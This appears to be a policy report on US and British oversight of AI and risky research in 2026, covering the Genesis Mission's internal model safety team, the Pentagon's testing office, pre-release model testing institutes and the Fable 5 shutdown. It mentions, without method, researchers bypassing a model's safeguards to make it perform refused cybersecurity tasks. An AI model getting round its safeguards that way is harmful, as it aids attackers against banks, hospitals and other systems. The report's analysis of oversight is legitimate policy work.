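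The government finished the first task in July 2026. Kratsios's office approved a policy on 20 July to replace the 2024 one, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The government published the policy on 28 July, almost 11 months after Trump's deadline. Genesis had announced its first research awards on 22 July, and its work on biology and automated laboratories had begun by March.

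The new policy is stricter than the old one. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that helps a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, an independent board will now decide on borderline projects, replacing reviews by the agencies that wanted to fund them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

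This takes the judgement away from the body that wants the research done, which very few programmes in this report have managed. It may also stop useful work. Of 40 projects the government had already suspended, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter regulation, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports a wider worry that vague wording will leave scientists unsure what they may do.

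The policy does much less about AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Kratsios's office will convene agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A Genesis team cannot use federal money to make a virus more transmissible in a laboratory, but if it trains a model that could help someone else do so, the agencies may look into that work.

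Other parts of the rewrite were still under way in the autumn. Agencies had 120 days, until the second half of November, to publish detailed guidance. In August, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, released a draft biosafety policy that would extend its rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. The NIH took comments until 19 October, and the old guidelines apply until it adopts a final version (NIH, 2026). The administration also wants to regulate privately funded research, but needs Congress to pass a law.

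### The safety team inside the model consortium

Genesis has people working on the safety of its models. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) provides shared tools to the teams that build them. *What is ModCon?*, a Department of Energy slide deck from April 2026, lists an eight-member AI security and safety team drawn from three laboratories.

They plan to have AI agents examine each model. The first agent collects the source code, design, weights and sample outputs, and writes a structured file on the model. Other agents then measure how uncertain the model's answers are, attack and defend it, and try to explain how it reaches its results. The modelling team receives a report with suggestions, and can run the agents on a laptop or have them run automatically whenever it changes the code.

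This design gives the agents access to the weights, which outside testers often lack, and lets them find faults while they are still easy to fix. Because the review runs alongside development, it also avoids most of the delay that makes reviews unpopular. Modelling teams seem to want the help. Five listed adversarial evaluation among their main research needs, although the survey covered few teams.

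However, the team belongs to the organisation whose models it checks. Its leader, Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also co-leads the larger group that develops ModCon's shared AI tools, and the consortium's stated mission is to accelerate the modelling teams' work. The slides describe the team making suggestions but mention no power to hold a model back. They describe the attacks as a way to "better secure the model", which is different from testing whether it would help a user make a toxin.

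ModCon's documentation could help an outside reviewer. Each model has a "card" describing its training data, intended uses, limitations and safety considerations, and the consortium had assembled more than 330 cards for models and agents by April. But the developers supply much of this information, and a card template cannot ensure that they looked for the worst uses.

ModCon is also building tools that retrain a model when new data show it has become inaccurate. This is sensible for a model that controls a particle accelerator, but it means a model can change after a reviewer has checked it, so the reviewer would need to repeat the important tests after each significant update.

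User vetting was also unfinished in March 2026. Department of Energy slides from that month, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, say that a group of experts from across the department was still "devising" the plan for cybersecurity and vetting.

According to the same slides, small research projects receive $500,000 to $750,000, and after six months the department decides whether they can move on to a larger award, based on whether the work looks likely to transform research. That would be a convenient time for the department to ask for a test of dangerous abilities as well. Even for the largest awards, $15 million over three years, stopping all work for two weeks would cost only about $190,000.

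Most projects would not need much testing. A model that predicts failures in the electricity grid should protect it, though an attacker might also find the predictions useful. Models for biology, chemistry and nuclear materials deserve more attention, especially if the department releases their weights. It has already launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative.

### The first year

On the mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions. The number of scientific challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and 20 federal agencies were taking part. The mission's consortium partners had pledged $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into operation in less than a year.

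These figures show that the department can organise quickly, but they measure activity, and it is too early to know how much the mission has sped up science. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. When a congressman asked how anyone would measure that, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether $1 trillion of spending produced what would once have cost $2 trillion.

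The $2.5 billion also differs from a budget of that size. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies are contributing computing time, access to models and similar help. A laboratory can use these to train or test a model, but not to pay an independent reviewer's salary.

The argument over where the rest of the money comes from began early. At a House Science Committee hearing on 10 June 2026, Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that the money stays in science because AI tools serve every scientific field (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Gil was still disputing reports of diverted funds in November (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

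The public figures partly support Foster. The department had put $320 million into the platform and offered about $294 million more for research teams, mostly from its regular annual budget, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP. Together, the two sums equal about 7 percent of a year's budget for the Office of Science, which funds much of American physics. But some of that money would have gone to AI or computing anyway, and a physicist who wins a Genesis award is still doing physics. To settle the dispute, an auditor would have to trace which projects lost money and what they would have received otherwise.

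The administration proposed cutting the department's Biological and Environmental Research programme by 54 percent. The cut would affect safety as well as budgets, because the department wants more biological models and would have fewer biologists to notice if one was dangerous.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work. Lawmakers had until 11 December 2026 to settle the budget or extend the old one.

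### Fewer outside eyes

Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the department's inspector general can all investigate Genesis. The questions in the June hearing were mostly about money, cancelled grants and a disputed climate report, but one exchange came closer to independent review. The department had merged six scientific advisory committees into one in September 2025, and Foster complained that it now announced projects "without the independent set of eyes".

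One of the six was ASCAC, the committee that had reviewed the plans for exascale computing. Wright answered that the department still hears from plenty of scientists in universities, companies and its own laboratories. That may well be true, but many of them hope for its funding, and the department can ignore a conversation more easily than a standing committee that meets in public.

The hearing also covered the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which manages large energy projects and is separate from Genesis. The Government Accountability Office had found that the demonstrations office lost 85 percent of its staff in 2025, including everyone who did independent assessments. Wright said that staff elsewhere in the department now oversaw its projects. Those staff work in the technical departments responsible for the projects.

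Congressional oversight also depends on getting answers. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, publicly demanded that the Department of Energy reply to overdue requests about cancelled awards (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*, 2026). A minority party can embarrass a department but usually cannot force it to hand over documents. If it waits months for a list of cancelled grants, it would probably wait at least as long for the test results of a sensitive model.

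### The Pentagon's testing office

The Defense Department already had the kind of reviewer that Genesis lacks. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because members doubted that the armed services were testing their weapons honestly. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The tests show whether the weapon works and whether it endangers its users, so they are part programme audit and part safety review.

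The law protects the director unusually well. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to Congress. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, can see any test record, and sends an annual report to Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, although the department can proceed even if the report is unfavourable.

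In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 48 positions cut, so most of the saving had to come from contractors and other outside support, which did much of the technical analysis.

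The director's office exists to check the services' testing, because the services want their weapons to succeed. The argument that it is redundant has some basis, since each service has its own testing agency, which runs most of the trials, while the director's staff approve the plans and check the conclusions. The evidence that the office caused serious delays is weak. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office examined the director's oversight and found few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost or schedule.

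CNN reported that the cut followed concern within the department about the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield. The department said it made the cut for efficiency. Whatever the motive, the office lost half its staff while the government was starting one of its most ambitious weapons programmes. As with Reagan's missile shield, nobody will be able to test the complete system against a real attack.

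The cut left the director's legal powers intact. The law requires "sufficient" professional staff but gives no number, and the defence secretary effectively decides what is sufficient. Congress gives the office its own line in the defence budget, but that did not guarantee that the department would keep the staff. The office oversees more than 200 programmes, and the cut raised the load from about two programmes per person to more than four. The director can still send Congress an honest report, but is more likely to miss something that belongs in it.

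| Question | ModCon's safety team | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Pentagon's testing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The Energy Department's laboratories | The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent; Congress funds it | The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent; the defence secretary controls staffing |
| What may it see? | Code, weights and outputs that model teams provide | Records and operations at defence nuclear sites, but not AI models in general | All records and data from tests |
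| Does it report before the decision? | It can, during development | Often | Yes, before full production of a major weapon |
| Can it stop or delay? | No, it makes suggestions | No, but the energy secretary must reply publicly | It can refuse a test plan, and full production must wait for its report |
| May it publish? | Through the department | Yes, without classified material | Yes, though some reports are restricted |

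The saving is about the price of four F-35 fighters. If the larger office would have stopped the department from buying four faulty aircraft a year, or equally expensive faulty software, the cut will lose money even without counting injuries. This is hard to check, because faults that a smaller staff misses do not appear in its reports.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, made speed an explicit priority. It launched seven leading projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, and required the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It treated testing, certification, and slow contracting and hiring as possible obstacles. A new board could waive requirements not set by statute.

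The strategy also accepted that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its operators intend. Vance made a similar judgement about the reactor near Detroit in 1956. Such a judgement may sometimes be right, because a soldier facing a drone attack can die waiting for a perfect defence. Software also changes much faster than aircraft, so a test process designed for aircraft could leave troops with models that are years old. But the strategy applied the judgement in advance to systems as different as office assistants and weapons, and a mistake by a weapon does far more harm.

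A month is long enough for standard tests of a chatbot. The Korea AI Safety Institute, with a small staff, completed an evaluation about every 12 days. But a month of testing cannot show how an agent behaves over several months in a headquarters where people have begun to rely on it.

The waiver board makes the legal source of each safeguard important. A statute requires the testing office's reports on major weapons, so the board cannot waive them. But many AI tools are not major weapons programmes, and most rules for them are internal policy. The best-known policy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Those officials work for the department, which can revise the directive, though Congress has required it to report changes.

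The strategy also reduced model suppliers' influence by calling for contracts that allow "any lawful use", which would remove a developer's own restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Hegseth moved to exclude it from defence work as a supply-chain risk. The department reasonably objected to letting a private company decide how the armed forces may fight. A supplier is also a poor substitute for a public reviewer, because it answers to its owners and can change its policies, but Anthropic's refusal was one of the few limits that the department could not waive by itself.

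Congress could still give reviewers at Genesis stronger protection than the Pentagon's testers had. Gil wants a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). That law could create an office to review the mission's riskiest models and set a minimum number of staff, so that a future secretary would need Congress's approval to halve it.

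## Testing AI models before release in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

Private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, so a government that wants to test one before its release has to get it from a company. In November 2023 the United States and Britain founded institutes to test these models. Neither institute could stop a release or make a company hand over a model. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to take two models off the market. That September it asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers until its own agencies had reviewed them.

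### Two institutes and their new names

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute later that year, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The American institute had the same name and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024.

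President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests, but did not require them to hand over the models. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of the tests. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their results afterwards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release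 tests.

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore has to defend the commercial interests of companies whose models it tests, which is a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict.

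The British institute uses "security" more broadly than this report does, to cover models that help an attacker as well as the theft of data and weights. The new names therefore did not end testing for dangerous abilities.

The two bodies differ more in resources. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes CAISI, the American body, as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

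### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Defenders can use such a model to repair their systems, and attackers can use it to break into them. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer would be able to:

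- ask the government whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Partners such as banks and power companies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. That time is valuable because the AI Security Institute found that leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. A 30-day head start is between a seventh and a quarter of that period.

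The order is narrow, however, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service also points out that developers can decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks.

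The NSA has its own uses for these models, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. On 5 June another presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. Using the models gives the government a good reason to test them carefully, since a faulty one could damage its own networks. But it also gives officials a reason to want the models quickly and to keep some of the test findings secret.

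### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, before the framework was in place, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

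According to the Atlantic Council, the directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account. In a demonstration the company saw, the method uncovered a few minor, previously known flaws, which Anthropic found other public models could discover without any trick. The company said the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders cannot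 tell who was right.

A brief precautionary shutdown can be reasonable even when the evidence is weak. If a bypass might let thousands of people attack hospitals or banks, losing a chatbot for a few days is a small harm by comparison. But the directive was badly matched to that danger, because an American criminal could exploit the bypass as easily as a foreign one. It shut down the whole service only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

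Anthropic says that its own staff, the American government, Britain's institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. None found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks, but Anthropic warned that narrower ones probably existed, and the Amazon researchers then found one. Even a well-resourced review will miss some faults, so somebody also needs a way to restrict a model after release.

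The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. These terms concern Anthropic's future conduct and do not explain why the government considered Fable 5 too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June.

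### Does this amount to licensing?

The June order expressly gives no authority for a compulsory licence, which is permission that a company must obtain before it acts. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar J. Benton Heath describes the system as resting on broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies may need permission anyway. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of making it generally available as planned. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

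The US government also took more control over early access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a July CNBC report that partners now needed officials' approval to receive early versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The companies had previously chosen those partners themselves.

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare that October, Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument he had made earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but officials now set the standards, choose the early users and influence the release date. Other companies could also see from the export controls what might happen if they refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, reached much the same conclusion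 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents.

Conner is probably right about the largest American developers, though most of the public evidence comes from two companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay to keep a good relationship with a large customer, even without the threat of export controls. But a company whose competitor has just lost its best product for 19 days will find it hard to treat a request as optional.

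The system lacks several protections that a proper licence would give developers. A company applying to build a nuclear reactor can read the rules, receive a written decision and challenge it in court, whereas Fable 5's developer had no published standard to meet and no clear route of appeal. The public also gained little, because officials did not have to publish their evidence for stopping the model or for letting it return.

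The power to stop a release is only one part of a safety review. The Commerce Department had more power over Fable 5 than NASA's safety panel has ever had over a spacecraft, but it was less independent and less open than the panel. The department also promotes American exports, and when it partly relaxed the controls, its spokesman said it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting security. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which made it harder to be sure that safety was the only motive.

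### Published criteria and appeals

The Atlantic Council proposes keeping the government's power to restrict a model while adding rules for how the government uses that power. CAISI would test models, and the export-control office could act only on a written finding from CAISI. The finding would have to show broad, continuing harm and reach congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

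The expiry rule would not have shortened the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have challenged it and Congress could have asked why a method that reportedly found minor flaws justified closing the whole service. An official who must write down the reason for an order may also issue a narrower order.

But the plan would leave the testers and enforcers in the same department. The commerce secretary could press CAISI for a finding the export-control office wanted, or discourage one that would hurt a favoured company. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and a separate budget.

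Linking testing to punishment is also risky, because a company that expects to lose a product over its disclosures may stop sharing unfinished models, and the testers would learn less. The Atlantic Council therefore wants review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. A law could go further and require every developer above a threshold to submit its model, so that honest companies would not be at a disadvantage.

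Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to provide a temporary power with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the government's new benchmark as a foundation for compulsory review, although the order rules out such review. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, including an AI Kill Switch Act, but that autumn the government was still relying on the June order and its existing powers.

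### The withheld framework

The US government finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but did not publish it. The American nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the freedom-of-information law and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, which would leave out open models.

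In September the government released 132 pages of records. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, these revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, replied that it was withholding all 30 of the remaining records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal:

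| Records | Pages | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework itself, dated 31 July 2026 |
| 1 | 7 | A draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | Messages to AI companies, mostly emails, naming partners cleared for early access |

The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal confidential business information. Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the agency most. The partner list comes from companies' confidential customer lists, and attackers might use it to choose targets.

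These arguments are much weaker for the rules on notice, deadlines and appeals, which would not help anyone break into a computer. The government could publish those rules and keep the technical tests secret, much as South Korea could publish its chip plants' exposure reports without their floor plans. Keeping the legal authority secret is also hard to justify. The only record the government identified on that point was a draft order, but a president cannot create a licensing power simply by writing one into an order.

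Secrecy makes favouritism possible, even if none has occurred. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets one political party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election and denies it to the other. Without a published list or criteria, the excluded party might never know.

### Britain loses early access

Britain's institute relied on the same companies. It helped to test Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, but Anthropic did not give it a later model, Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was part of a pattern, since Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute twice within a month. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

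Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and expected to go first "because they're American companies".

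The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in American banks and power stations, each additional group that has it makes a leak slightly more likely, and defenders need time to fix the weaknesses. But Britain is a close ally, and its testers had already handled such models. The official also said that testing in America first had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped the British from testing Fable 5 before its release.

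The companies' nationality gives the American government a reason to review their models, but it does not justify excluding other testers. A flaw that lets a user plan an attack on a British hospital matters in Britain wherever the developer is based. The June order covers models according to their cyber abilities, while the British institute also studies other risks.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request becoming public and access being restored. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld a model when the first report appeared.

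### When access becomes a national asset

The British institute is more independent of the American AI industry than CAISI is. The American government does not appoint the institute's head or pay its staff, and the institute has no duty to defend American companies from foreign regulation. But the White House was also able to exclude it because it is foreign. CAISI has a stronger claim to access but less distance from the officials who want American AI to succeed.

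The British institute can lose access to American models at any time, which gives it a reason to soften its reports. If it found a serious fault in a model a week before launch, publishing the finding might protect users, but it might also annoy the developer and the White House, which could delay the institute's access to the next model. Nobody has shown that the institute has softened a report for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell, because they would not see what the institute chose not to publish.

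Losing one of two reviewers can also let more faults through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American testers find 60 percent of serious faults, British testers find 50 percent, and one team's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the other finds it:

> faults that both miss = 40 percent × 50 percent = 20 percent

The Americans alone would miss 40 percent of the faults, so the second review would halve the number missed. The benefit is smaller if the teams look in the same places. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States and several other countries already use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Shared tools save money and make results easier to compare, but the two institutes should keep some methods different.

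If the American review takes 30 days and the British one takes 14, running them at the same time takes 30 days, while starting the British review after the American one ends takes 44. The longer wait would tempt a developer in a hurry to skip the British review, which would also be harder to justify by the earlier break-even calculation. The White House could avoid this delay and still address its worry about leaks by letting British staff test the model on secure American computers during the American review.

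| Question | CAISI | NSA and its partners under the June order | Commerce's export-control office | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The Commerce Department | The American government | The Commerce Department | The British government |
| What may it see? | Models that developers agree to share | Models that developers submit, for up to 30 days | Mostly evidence from others, since testing is not its main job | Models that developers agree to share, if Washington does not object |
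| Does it report before the decision? | Yes, if it gets early access | Yes, before trusted partners get the model | Not in June, when it acted after release | Yes, if it gets early access |
| Can it stop or delay? | No | The order gives it no such power, though OpenAI waited for approval | Yes | No |
| May it publish? | Through the Commerce Department | It can share assessments with developers, but the framework is secret | Yes, but it published no explanation for the Fable 5 order | Yes, and it publishes some results |

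Other countries have even less early access to models. South Korea's institute had tested none of its first 42 models before release. If the United States can interrupt access for one of its closest allies, a smaller partner cannot safely base its whole safety policy on getting American models early.

### Britain's sovereignty plan

British politicians have responded partly by trying to depend less on the United States. A committee of MPs warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. In October 2026 the government's science advisers urged it to write a sovereignty plan, warning that Britain risked becoming merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's plan at £1.1 billion,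 including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chips.

The British government created a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. Ministers will judge the unit on whether British AI grows, while the AI Security Institute is supposed to find dangers. Both developed in the science and technology department, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has to promote AI as well as protect the public from it. Separate budgets reduce this conflict, since the unit does not pay for the institute's tests. But a minister who had announced a large investment in a British model would not welcome an institute report that delayed the model's launch.

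Public funding does not make testing compulsory for a model. Like South Korea, Britain could close this gap without a new law by making a safety test a condition of investment or of time on the new supercomputer.

Most British projects would need only a brief check, but biology projects deserve more attention, as they do in the Genesis Mission. OpenBind, one of the Sovereign AI Unit's first projects, is producing data on how molecules attach to proteins, so that AI can help design drugs. A powerful model trained on such data might also help someone design a harmful molecule.

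Testing British models would give the institute secure access to at least some systems, whatever the US government decided. It would also be a new test of the institute's independence, because until now it has mostly examined foreign companies' products.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could also serve as a centre for Britain's growing AI-testing industry, which the government has estimated could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute could supply common tools and help the government decide what testing to require. That would increase the number of skilled reviewers, but if ministers also judged the institute on the industry's sales, it would have a reason to favour tests that British companies could sell. Giving any sales target to another body would be safer.

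### Calls for a British law

On 12 October 2026, the day after the report that Britain had regained access, the minister Narayan gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament therefore created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. They could enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical experts but no law entitles them to inspect anything.

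Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to compulsory testing. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill. Such a bill could require developers to submit their most capable models to the institute before offering them in Britain, and let the institute delay a release for a limited time if it found a serious danger.

A British law would have less effect on American companies than on British ones. If the US government told a company not to share a model and the British government required it to, the company could comply with both by launching later in Britain. British users would wait, while people elsewhere could already use the model to attack British targets. Ministers could still use the law in negotiations, because Britain is a large market and companies dislike leaving it out, whereas the institute can currently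 offer only goodwill.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He has indicated that the international principles should come before a British bill.

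Other countries' testers need the consent of the United States to see its companies' models, which an international agreement could secure but a British law could not. Negotiations among the G20, which includes both China and the United States, could easily take longer than the development of several more generations of models. Meanwhile, Britain could ask the United States for a narrower commitment to give the institute access at the same time as American agencies.
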